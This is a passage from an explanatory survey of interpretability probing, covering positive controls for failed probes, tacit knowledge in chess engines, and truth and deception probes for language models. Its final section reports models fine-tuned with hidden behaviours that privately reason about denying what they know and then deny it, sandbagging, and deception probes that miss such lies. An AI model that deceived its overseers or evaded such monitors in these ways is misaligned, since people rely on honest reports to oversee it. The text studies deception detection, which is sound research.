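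The vectors fit this account. The same vector works for every country, so it can't specify Paris or Rome. When Nadaf passed the vectors through the output layer, the top tokens were mostly nonsense, even for vectors that gave more than 90% accuracy. The vector for first letters was a partial exception, because in Llama it gave mostly single characters, though not the correct ones.

Decoding the runs again after adding the function vector gives more direct evidence. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, where no decoder could read synonyms before, the share of synonyms among the output layer's top ten tokens rose by up to 61 percentage points. So the model apparently computed the answer once the vector had set the task.

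Billa's main result is that the output layer's accuracy was a good predictor of how well steering worked across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. This seems to conflict with the function vector results, but Billa's vectors do a different job. Each is the average activation for one answer, such as "Spanish", minus the average for other answers. Unlike a function vector, which sets a task, such a vector has to point towards a token that the output layer can recognize.

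One of Nadaf's results is harder to explain. When the vector for capitals was active in Llama, steering reached 88% accuracy, but the correct capital was among the output layer's top ten tokens at most 7.8% of the time. The two figures should roughly agree, because the output layer's reading at the last layer is the model's prediction of the next token. The difference probably comes from the scoring. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the output layer's reading was scored only on the very next one. An answer like "the city of Paris" would therefore count as a success for steering but a failure for the output layer's reading.

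### A positive control for the non-linear probe

The five failures mean little unless the neural network would have detected the answers had they been present. Researchers can check this with a positive control, running the same method on cases where they know the feature is present.

In Nadaf's results, the output layer could read the answer in 61 pairs, but the neural network passed its test in only 20 of those. For capitals in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the output layer had the correct answer among its top ten tokens 93% of the time, while the neural network never did.

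The likely reason is that Nadaf tested the neural network only on questions it had not seen in training. That is normally good practice, but nearly every country has its own capital, so most of the correct answers in the test had never been correct in training. The network has a separate output for every token in the vocabulary, and it can't learn when to choose a token that was never correct in training.

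Object colours have the opposite problem, because there are only about eight answers and a decoder can put the correct one in its top ten by listing them all. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, a copy of the probe trained on shuffled answers scored 98.5%. The real probe needed to beat that by five points, so it was bound to fail, since even a perfect score would have been only 1.5 points higher.

The control results differ by task:

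| Task | Pairs the output layer could read | Of these, pairs the neural network could read |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 5 | 0 |
| Object colours | 3 | 0 |
| First letters | 3 | 3 |

So the positive control worked for only one of the five unreadable pairs, first letters in the base version of Llama. Steering was fairly weak there, averaging 36% accuracy.

### Why a failure can still be informative

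Some researchers nevertheless regard failed probes as valuable. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so tracking tense could not help. A probe could still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses.

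Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. Without them, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not the training sentences differed in tense. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a task requires the feature. Ravichander and colleagues write that a negative result "can be more meaningful than a positive one". If a network does a task well without some piece of information, the task doesn't require it.

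That argument is valid, but it assumes that the feature is absent, and a failed probe is only evidence of absence. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, a philosophical defence of the view that these models have representations, compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but an adult may also succeed where the child gets stuck. Yetman therefore considers one failed probe poor evidence that a feature is absent, but the failure of all attempted probes strong, though not conclusive, evidence.

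### How much a failure should change one's mind

Bayes's rule makes this more precise. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the feature is present, and let s be the share of features known to be present that the method finds. Suppose also that the method correctly finds nothing in 95% of cases where the feature is absent. Then

P(present | failure) = (1 − s)·p / [(1 − s)·p + 0.95·(1 − p)]

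If p is 0.5 and the method finds 80% of known features, the result is

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.575 ≈ 0.17

With a method that finds only 30% of known features, the probability falls only to about 0.42. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much depends on the method:

| Known features found | After a failure, from 0.5 | After a failure, from 0.9 | After a success, from 0.5 |
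|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The row for 30% matches Yetman's comparison with the child. When a method finds only 30% of known features, a success raises the probability that the feature is there from 0.5 to 0.86, while a failure hardly lowers it. When a method finds 95% of known features, success and failure are equally informative. A negative result is therefore weak evidence only when the method often misses features that are there.

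The third column is for cases where there was already good reason to expect the feature, for example because the network performs a task that seems to require it. In these cases, the feature is still more likely present than absent even after a fairly good method fails to find it.

Nadaf's neural network found the answer in 20 of 61 known cases (33%), so its failure would lower a 0.5 probability that the answer is present to about 0.41. The success rate varies widely between tasks. The network found none of the five known cases for synonyms, so another failure there would be almost no evidence that the answer is absent. It found all three for first letters, so a failure there would be stronger evidence, although three cases are too few to estimate the rate well.

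### Choosing a good control

A positive control, which tests the probe on a known feature, is useful only if that feature is about as hard to find as the one in question. A probe that finds "planning" in long passages, where the evidence is spread over many tokens, may still miss a feature signaled by a single "because". The two features should be about equally common and strong, and the researcher should use the same layer, tokens and number of examples for both. For example, the researcher could add a known direction to the activations at lower and lower strengths until the probe stops finding it, which would show how faint a feature of that kind the method can detect.

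Such a control also helps to measure the effect of several ordinary problems that make probes fail:

- **Wrong layer.** For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", Billa's non-linear probe predicted the next item with about 90% accuracy at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, while the output layer found nothing before layer 18.
- **Too little data.** The non-linear colour probe for Othello-GPT was less accurate when Garg trained it on fewer positions.
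- **Bad labels.** Ravichander and colleagues labelled tense automatically, and their labels agreed with those of an earlier dataset 89% of the time. A probe that reproduced one set perfectly would score only 89% on the other.
- **Information in several places.** In another of their experiments, the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. It made a separate vector for each string, so neither vector alone could show whether the letters matched, although the two together could.

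If the network stores the feature being tested on a curve or in some other unexpected form, a positive control that uses a feature stored along an ordinary direction will make the method look better at finding the tested feature than it is.

### When several probes fail together

Trying many probes, as Yetman advises, helps most if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose that three methods each find half of all known features, and that the starting probability that the feature is present is again 0.5. If their errors are independent, all three will miss a present feature only 12.5% of the time, and three failures lower the probability to about 0.13. If they always fail together, the first failure lowers the probability to about 0.34, and the other two don't change it.

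Nadaf's three decoders are closer to the second case. They were all applied to the same token, in runs where the model often wasn't about to output the answer. A probe at a later token, or in a run with the vector added, would have been a more independent test than a larger neural network at the same token.

If many independent methods fail and their positive controls work, the better explanation is that the network doesn't represent the feature. Yetman infers that the network then probably uses a strategy without representations, such as a look-up table (a stored list of inputs and outputs). But a look-up table can't explain correct answers to new inputs. If the network gives those too, either the probes have still missed something or its knowledge of the feature is tacit.

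## Chess engines and knowledge that is never explicitly represented

If a network's knowledge of a feature is tacit, there is no internal state for a probe to find, so better probes and positive controls would not help. Philosophers raised this possibility long before anyone probed a neural network, and their standard example is a chess program. Researchers have since probed chess networks in some detail, so chess is also a good place to test the objection.

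### The program that wanted its queen out

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that thinking consists of operations on sentences in a mental language. On this view, believing something requires an internal sentence with that meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes an objection from Daniel Dennett's 1977 review of the book. Dennett had heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing that queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early", and the tendency emerged from other things the program did.

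Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, objects that searching the code is not enough, because a program can build a representation while it runs. He imagines several programs that would all fit the designer's remark:

| Why the queen comes out early | What exists inside the program during a game |
|---|---|
| A rule sets the goal of moving the highest-rated available piece, which early on is the queen | An explicit goal to move the queen |
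| The program tries low-rated pieces first, but rejects most early moves as too tame | The current stage of the search, but no goal about the queen |
| Good opponents frustrate its plans until only the queen can protect its knights | No general preference for early queen moves |
| The code contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, move the queen" | An instruction that the program carries out but can't reason about |

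Only the program that sets itself a goal explicitly represents that it should move its queen. The other program executes an instruction, and Cummins compares it to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching.

A probe could still succeed on some knowledge that is not explicit. In another of Cummins's examples, a program that diagnoses faulty circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified that the power supply works. By then it has this information, though it may not have recorded it anywhere. A probe with access to the instruction the program was executing would predict the state of the power supply perfectly.

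A probe can't test whether the program represents the general rule in the queen example. To train a probe, a researcher needs some inputs where the feature is present and others where it is absent, but a fixed tendency to move the queen early is the same for every input. A probe can still test whether the program represents "it is early in the game" or "a queen move is best here", because these vary from position to position. So the objection matters for failed probes only when the tacit knowledge concerns something that varies between inputs.

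### Why some knowledge has to be tacit

Dennett developed the idea in his 1983 essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, which distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation. Information is implicit if it follows logically from what a system represents explicitly. For example, a full description of a chess position implies whether Black can give checkmate on the next move, even if nobody has worked it out. Working it out takes know-how, which may be tacit.

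Dennett argues by regress that some knowledge must be tacit. Suppose a player knows how knights move because their brain stores the rule as a sentence. Some part of the brain then has to read the sentence and apply it to the knight on the board. If that part needed a stored rule for applying rules, another part would have to apply that one, and so on without end. So some part must be able to apply a rule without a stored rule for doing so. A mental copy of the chessboard doesn't remove the problem, because choosing a move on the copy is as hard as choosing one on the real board.

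Fodor could accept Dennett's example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he distinguished mental representations from the rules for manipulating them, and held that a system can have the rules built in. He required an explicit representation only for a thought that acts as a cause in a mental process. Dennett's chess program never consults a rule about its queen, so Fodor's theory doesn't predict that it stores one.

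In a neural network, this is roughly the difference between activations and weights. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Of its 360 attention heads, they identified by inspection 22 whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. The knight heads pass information between squares a knight's move apart, so the network can apply the rule without an activation that represents how knights move.

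The regress argument therefore shows that any network has some tacit knowledge. But all of it could be knowledge of fixed rules, which the linear representation hypothesis need not cover. Tacit knowledge is a problem for the strong form only if some of it is about features that vary.

### AlphaZero's reasons

Smith argues in a 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis that a program's behavior can reflect knowledge that is never explicitly represented. The example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and that combines a neural network with a tree search. For each position, the network estimates how good each move is and how the game will end. The search uses these estimates to choose which continuations to explore. The program then usually plays the move it has explored most.

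Suppose AlphaZero rates move A above move B. Smith allows that the network may explicitly represent something about the strength of the two resulting positions. But if A is rated higher because a very deep search gave better results for it on average, the reasons for the rating may not be represented anywhere, and only the system as a whole embodies them.

In its training games, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. Suppose 620 of them began with move A and led to an average expected score of 0.58, while 180 began with move B and averaged 0.49. The program stores these four numbers, so the comparison between A and B is explicit. But if A is better because it traps a bishop six moves later, that fact is spread over hundreds of explored positions, and the program never has to summarize it.

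The example is less of a problem for the linear representation hypothesis than it first seems, because the search is an ordinary program that runs outside the network. Probes of the network's activations would miss the reasons because those reasons are also outside the network. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and uses AlphaZero only as a clear proof that tacit computation exists.

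Smith is mainly concerned with AI safety. Some researchers had hoped to catalogue all of a model's features and check that none was dangerous. This would work only if a model could not pursue a goal without representing it explicitly. Smith points out that many animals behave as if they were maximizing reproductive success, although they have only a large collection of separate behaviours that together have this effect. A model might likewise pursue a goal, or deceive people, without having any feature for this that a catalogue could list.

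In a later review of the essay, Smith stood by the general argument but wished the essay had been bolder, with a title saying that the hypothesis is wrong. Smith also admitted that the point about tacit representation comes almost directly from Dennett. Smith still considers that point one of the most important in the essay, although far fewer researchers now hold the view Smith criticized.

### Tacit or just not found

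Smith concedes two points. First, the decision itself has to be explicit somewhere, because some variable must correspond to choosing A over B. A probe for the choice should therefore succeed if it is applied in the right place, though it would reveal little that one couldn't learn by watching the move. Second, researchers who only want to find examples of dangerous features need just the weak form of the hypothesis. Tacit knowledge is a problem for those who want a guarantee that nothing is missing.

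A more serious problem is that calling knowledge "tacit" can explain any failed probe. Someone who had seen only the failed linear probes for Othello-GPT's colours could have called the network's knowledge of the board tacit, and would have been wrong. Unless the claim rules out some possible result, it can't be tested, just as the claim that a feature is linearly represented can't be tested if researchers redefine the feature whenever a probe fails.

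Pimentel and colleagues showed that a network's activations normally contain all the information in its input. In Dennett's terms, every feature that one can compute from the input is therefore at least implicit in the activations, so "tacit" also can't just mean that no probe could decode the feature.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed measuring explicitness by how much computation a system needs to extract the information. The numeral "5" represents five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" because a reader has to calculate the root first. On this measure, explicitness comes in degrees and depends on the reader. Someone who has memorized the powers of five can extract the answer from the second expression almost immediately. *Explicitness with psychological ground* contrasts this "process view" with a "structural view" and proposes an intermediate view, which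 also treats explicitness as a matter of degree but keeps a structural requirement.

Kirsh's measure resembles Xu and colleagues' usable information, except that the system itself extracts the information, rather than a family of probes. It therefore supports using probes with the same form as the part of the network that reads the activations, as does Pimentel and colleagues' architectural bottleneck principle. In the AlphaZero example, the comparison between A and B is far from explicit before the search, because extracting it takes hundreds of simulations, and fully explicit afterwards.

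This makes it possible to say what would count as evidence for tacit knowledge:

- **A mechanism.** The best evidence would be an account of how the network produces the behaviour without a state for the feature, as in Cummins's programs.
- **Piecemeal interventions.** If many separate heuristics produce the behaviour, disabling one should affect only some of the cases. With an explicit representation, a single change should affect every behaviour that depends on the feature, unless the network keeps several copies.
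- **Limited use.** Cummins requires that explicit knowledge be available as a premise in reasoning. A network that explicitly represents a feature should therefore be able to learn a new task that uses it fairly easily, while tacit knowledge may work only in the task where the network learned it.

A failed probe provides none of this evidence.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero's network is a good test because it learned without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed it for concepts that human players use. Some, such as king safety and mobility, came from the handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

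Researchers trained linear probes for chess concepts on each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks, using positions from 100,000 recorded games. They usually used about 100,000 positions per concept. Each block has 16,384 activations, so they penalized the probes for using many of them. As controls, they trained the same kind of probe on the network's input instead of its activations, and trained others to predict random targets. They repeated the analysis at many points during AlphaZero's training.

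By the tenth block, a linear probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R² above 0.75. The same probe did very badly early in training and began to improve substantially only after step 16,000 of a million, so its later success is hard to attribute to the probe alone.

The most interesting concept for the question of tacit knowledge is whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. The input describes the position, so the threat is implicit in it but never stated. The probe's accuracy rose throughout the network as the network made the threat more explicit. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself, and not only AlphaZero's search, looks at least one move ahead.

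Knowledge that is readable from one chess engine's evaluation can be built into another engine's search instead. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 of these where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further during an exchange of pieces, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the coming capture. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does need to account for it.

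Probe accuracy was low in every block for the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and it stayed near zero for a few other concepts. Several possible explanations for the pawn result don't require tacit knowledge. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty was partly responsible, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe has to read many activations to count them. The bishop concept is also an interaction, like XOR, because a pawn on a light square counts only if the bishop is on light squares too. The network may also never compute this number, because it has no obvious need for it.

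For other concepts, such as the overall score for threats, probe accuracy peaked in an early block and then fell sharply. The later blocks may have discarded the information after using it, or they may store it non-linearly. McGrath and colleagues can't tell which, and they stress that their probes measure correlation and don't show whether the network uses the information. They also note that no value of R² marks the point where a network begins to represent a concept.

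Smith took the AlphaZero example from a talk about *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023). The researchers found chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal representations without using human labels, and kept only those that they could teach to another AI system and that did not already appear in human games. They then tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn the concepts from example positions. So researchers can find an internal state for at least some of the chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and human players lack.

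### Future moves in Leela

A one-move threat is a simple fact about a position. Jenner and colleagues looked for something closer to a reason, the later moves that make a first move good. They studied Leela's network without any external search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and on its own it is rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It might play this well using only patterns in the current position, in which case the reasons for its moves would be tacit.

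They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning first move. They removed the puzzles Leela got wrong and those a weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple patterns might be enough for the easier ones. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and on the third move, counting both players' moves, a rook gives checkmate on h4.

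First, the researchers tested which squares matter. They altered each puzzle slightly, for instance by adding a piece, so that Leela's move changed but the weaker network was hardly affected. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations on one square with those from the altered version. Doing this at layer 10 on the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares averaged 0.55.

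They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. A single number in the head's attention pattern controls this connection. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the pattern's other 4,095 numbers to zero together.

Finally, they trained a probe to find the square where the third move lands. If t is the first move's square and y is any square on the board, the probe computes

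score(y) = (U·h(y)) · (V·h(t)) + c

where h is the activation vector of a square and the training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The square with the highest score is the prediction. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

This is a bilinear probe, like the one Hewitt and Liang used for grammar, and it has the same form as the calculation of an attention head's scores. It is the right test by Kirsh's standard because an attention head could extract the third move in one step. The experiment doesn't show whether a standard linear probe on a single square would have found the move.

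Jenner and colleagues' results cover only difficult puzzles that Leela solves. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The study also follows a single line of play, so it doesn't show whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela does compare them, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

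So part of what makes a move good can be read from Leela's activations, even though the network has no search. This shows that intuitive-looking play isn't enough to conclude that a system's reasons are tacit. It is consistent with Smith's argument, which was only that reasons can be tacit.

### Leela's caution

A preference for safe moves is a better candidate for tacit knowledge in the same network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a version of the logit lens to decode a move from each of Leela's intermediate layers. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Using nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

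The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and blocking the same attention connection still made the correct first move less likely. Leela has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. So although a decision must be explicit somewhere, the network does not always act on one that is explicit in an intermediate layer.

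In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. To measure this caution, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's scores for concepts such as king safety. For each layer they calculated

preference for a concept = Σ (probability of a move) × (change in the concept's score after that move)

with the sum over all legal moves. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This is usually sensible, since the later layers also play much better chess overall.

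The formula measures which moves a layer favours, but it doesn't identify a state that represents caution. Sandmann and colleagues then calculated which change to the activations would most reduce the preference, averaged it over ordinary positions, and added the resulting vector during the puzzles. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random vectors had much less effect.

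Any preference that depends smoothly on the activations has some direction that reduces it fastest, whether or not the network represents the preference explicitly. So finding this direction doesn't show that the network stores caution along it. Sandmann and colleagues say they don't know how the network implements its caution. "It thinks it should play safe" is therefore much like the designer's remark about the queen. It predicts Leela's moves well, although nobody has found a state in the network that represents it.

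Caution may vary between positions, so researchers could test for such a state by looking for a direction at layer 13 that predicts how cautious Leela will be in each position. They could then check whether changing it shifts several kinds of cautious behaviour together, such as protecting the king, avoiding sacrifices and answering threats. If each kind needed its own change, Leela's caution would more likely be a collection of separate habits.

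## Truth and deception probes that fail on new data

Developers and auditors would like to rely on probes to tell them whether a language model is honest, so missing a lie can be harmful. Truth probes predict whether a statement is true, and deception probes predict whether the model's own reply is deceptive. Both often work well on data similar to their training data but badly on other data, and the first well-known failure involved the word "not".

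### Early truth probes and negation

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks, or probes, to predict from a language model's activations whether statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" are true. The probes also worked on a topic left out of training, which suggested that they had detected a general representation of truth.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent for scientific facts.

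| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts, probe trained on affirmative statements | Negated facts, after adding negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". Better data can rule out some of these candidates but not all, because researchers can only train on statements whose truth they can label with confidence.

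Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude that LLaMA has no representation of truth. They think whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. The low scores on negated statements even suggest that the activations contain some information about whether those statements are true, since reversing the answers of a probe with 37% accuracy gives 63% accuracy. But they warn against treating the reversed answers as the model's beliefs, just as a good forecast made by reversing an uncle's bad stock tips isn't what the uncle believes.

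They also tested CCS, which looks for truth without labels by training a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. On LLaMA its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect the negation. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 can't prevent this, because many properties besides truth meet that requirement. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) therefore includes a control that replaces "not" with a meaningless string.

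### Truth multiplied by polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found an explanation for the failure on negated statements that doesn't require the truth feature to be missing. They mainly studied layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activations as

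a = μ + t·g + t·p·q

where μ is the average for statements on that topic. The vector g is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both polarities. Along q, true affirmative statements lie ahead of false ones, but for negated statements the order is reversed. Its coefficient t·p is a product of two signs, and so an XOR, like the colour of an Othello disc.

In affirmative statements p is always +1, which gives

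a = μ + t·(g + q)

True and false statements then differ along g + q, so a linear probe tends to learn that mixture, as with the XORs in LLaMA-2 when one feature stays constant in training. On a negated statement, after subtracting μ, the probe's score is

(g + q)·(t·g − t·q) = t·(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

The score has the right sign if g is longer than q, and is always 0 if they are equally long. If q is longer, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. In the table, g has length 1 and is perpendicular to q.

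| Statement | t | p | t·p | Score if q has length 1 | Score if q has length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +5 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +3 |

The remedy is to train on both polarities. If each polarity has as many true statements as false ones, the average true activation minus the average false one is

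2g + 2·(average of p)·q

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the average of p is 0 and only g remains. This may also explain why adding negated statements helped Levinstein and Herrmann's probes so little. They added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, which leaves the average of p at about 0.93. Their probes were not linear, so the formula applies only roughly, but separating g from q would still have improved the probes' fit to the training data only slightly.

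Bürger and colleagues tested g on topics left out of training, and it classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. On its own, q was accurate for affirmative statements but almost always wrong for negated ones. They then built a lie detector from g and a direction for polarity. On new topics, the detector was 93.9% accurate, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary linear probe trained on both polarities. On statements joined by "and" or "or", the detector was 75.1% accurate and the ordinary probe 70.2%.

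The difference was larger for lies that the model produced itself. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites, and a buyer asks about pests. One of the researchers sorted the replies by hand. Excluding ambiguous replies, there were 49 lies and 55 truthful ones, on which the new detector was 95% accurate and the ordinary probe 79%.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. At layer 7, q explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and g only 9%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers g explained more than q. The formula predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will be wrong about negated ones in early layers, near chance around layer 12 and right later on. They did find an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to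 10 and good transfer in the middle layers. They regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

A probe's failure on negated statements at layer 7 doesn't show that the whole model lacks a more general truth direction, since one appears a few layers later. But truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic and for statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany, and transfer fell as the number of steps increased. Probes trained on bare statements also did poorly when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth probes transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to other formats.

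Even g may not be a basic feature. After Bürger and colleagues removed g and q from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They suggest that the model has other features that correlate with truth only within one topic. A probe trained on a single topic may learn one of those instead of g.

### Deception probes and harder tests

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes for deception on activations from pairs of contrasting prompts. They reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

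The correction matters a great deal for interpreting a negative result. Suppose a reply has a 50% chance of being deceptive before the test. If the probe catches 96% of deceptive replies, a negative result lowers that chance to about 4%. If it catches 73.2%, a negative result lowers the chance only to about 21%. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) gives the study's AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't reveal this kind of error.

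Such probes did worse on later tests. Cooney and colleagues report that balanced accuracy was near chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark that includes both lies that models were prompted to tell and lies that they learned in fine-tuning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. Another team found that similar probes performed poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which raised the possibility that probes fail on more capable models.

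Cooney and colleagues tested this on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, using prompts that led the models to lie about facts they could otherwise state correctly. They compared four detectors: a probe like the one from 2025, a new probe trained on follow-up questions such as "did you lie?", a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers, and a language model that reads the written reasoning. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71, so greater capability doesn't seem to make prompted lies harder to detect.

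Lies that come from training are harder to detect. The researchers fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to produce 13 models with hidden behaviours. One responds as if the user is female. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When asked directly whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its private reasoning that it does and should deny knowing, then denies it.

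On these models, the older probe and the probability classifier had median balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.52, and the new probe reached 0.65. The medians for these methods were 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies from the original Qwen models. The detector that reads the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers chose models whose reasoning reveals the hidden belief.

This is direct evidence against treating a deception probe's failure to fire as a sign of honesty. The belief about the user's gender changed the translation and appeared in the reasoning, so it was present, and the denial contradicted it. The result does not show whether the model has a separate feature for lying that the probes missed.

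### Why a deception probe may miss

A probe may miss deception because it learned the wrong thing from its training data. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues give an extreme example in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, which studies sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Their detector, which used embeddings of the text rather than the model's activations, caught 89% of cases when the deceptive and honest texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. It had learned to tell the models apart, which it could do just as well when both models were honest.

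Anthropic raises the related hypothesis that detectors learn the wrong features from "off-policy" lies, which the tested model did not produce itself. If bad training data are the cause, the same kind of probe should catch the missed lies when retrained on data without the confounding difference.

The probe may also have learned to detect one kind of lie when the new data contains another. The lie detection case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) checks for this by training a probe on one setting from Liars' Bench and scoring it on others. If a new probe trained on the missed kind of lie succeeds, the model has readable information about it, although the two kinds may not share a direction.

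Some deception involves no false statement. An estate agent who says "the last inspection found no termites" may be telling the truth about an inspection ten years ago. A truth probe that classifies this sentence as true is working correctly. Berger (2026, *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*) found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A better truth probe would not detect this kind of deception, because the deception depends on what the listener will infer.

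In other cases, a correct probe may appear to fail because the label is wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the reliable examples needed to test a detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Labeling a reply as strategically deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and wants, and they describe three ways researchers can get this wrong.

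First, the behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned to respond to the name without trying to mislead them. To find out, researchers have to vary what the model has reason to believe about its listener and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

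Second, the model may be playing a role. In one prompt from a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach and described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often named AI safety researchers. A model that treats the exchange as fiction may not intend to mislead anyone, and the same doubt applies to the estate agent scenarios.

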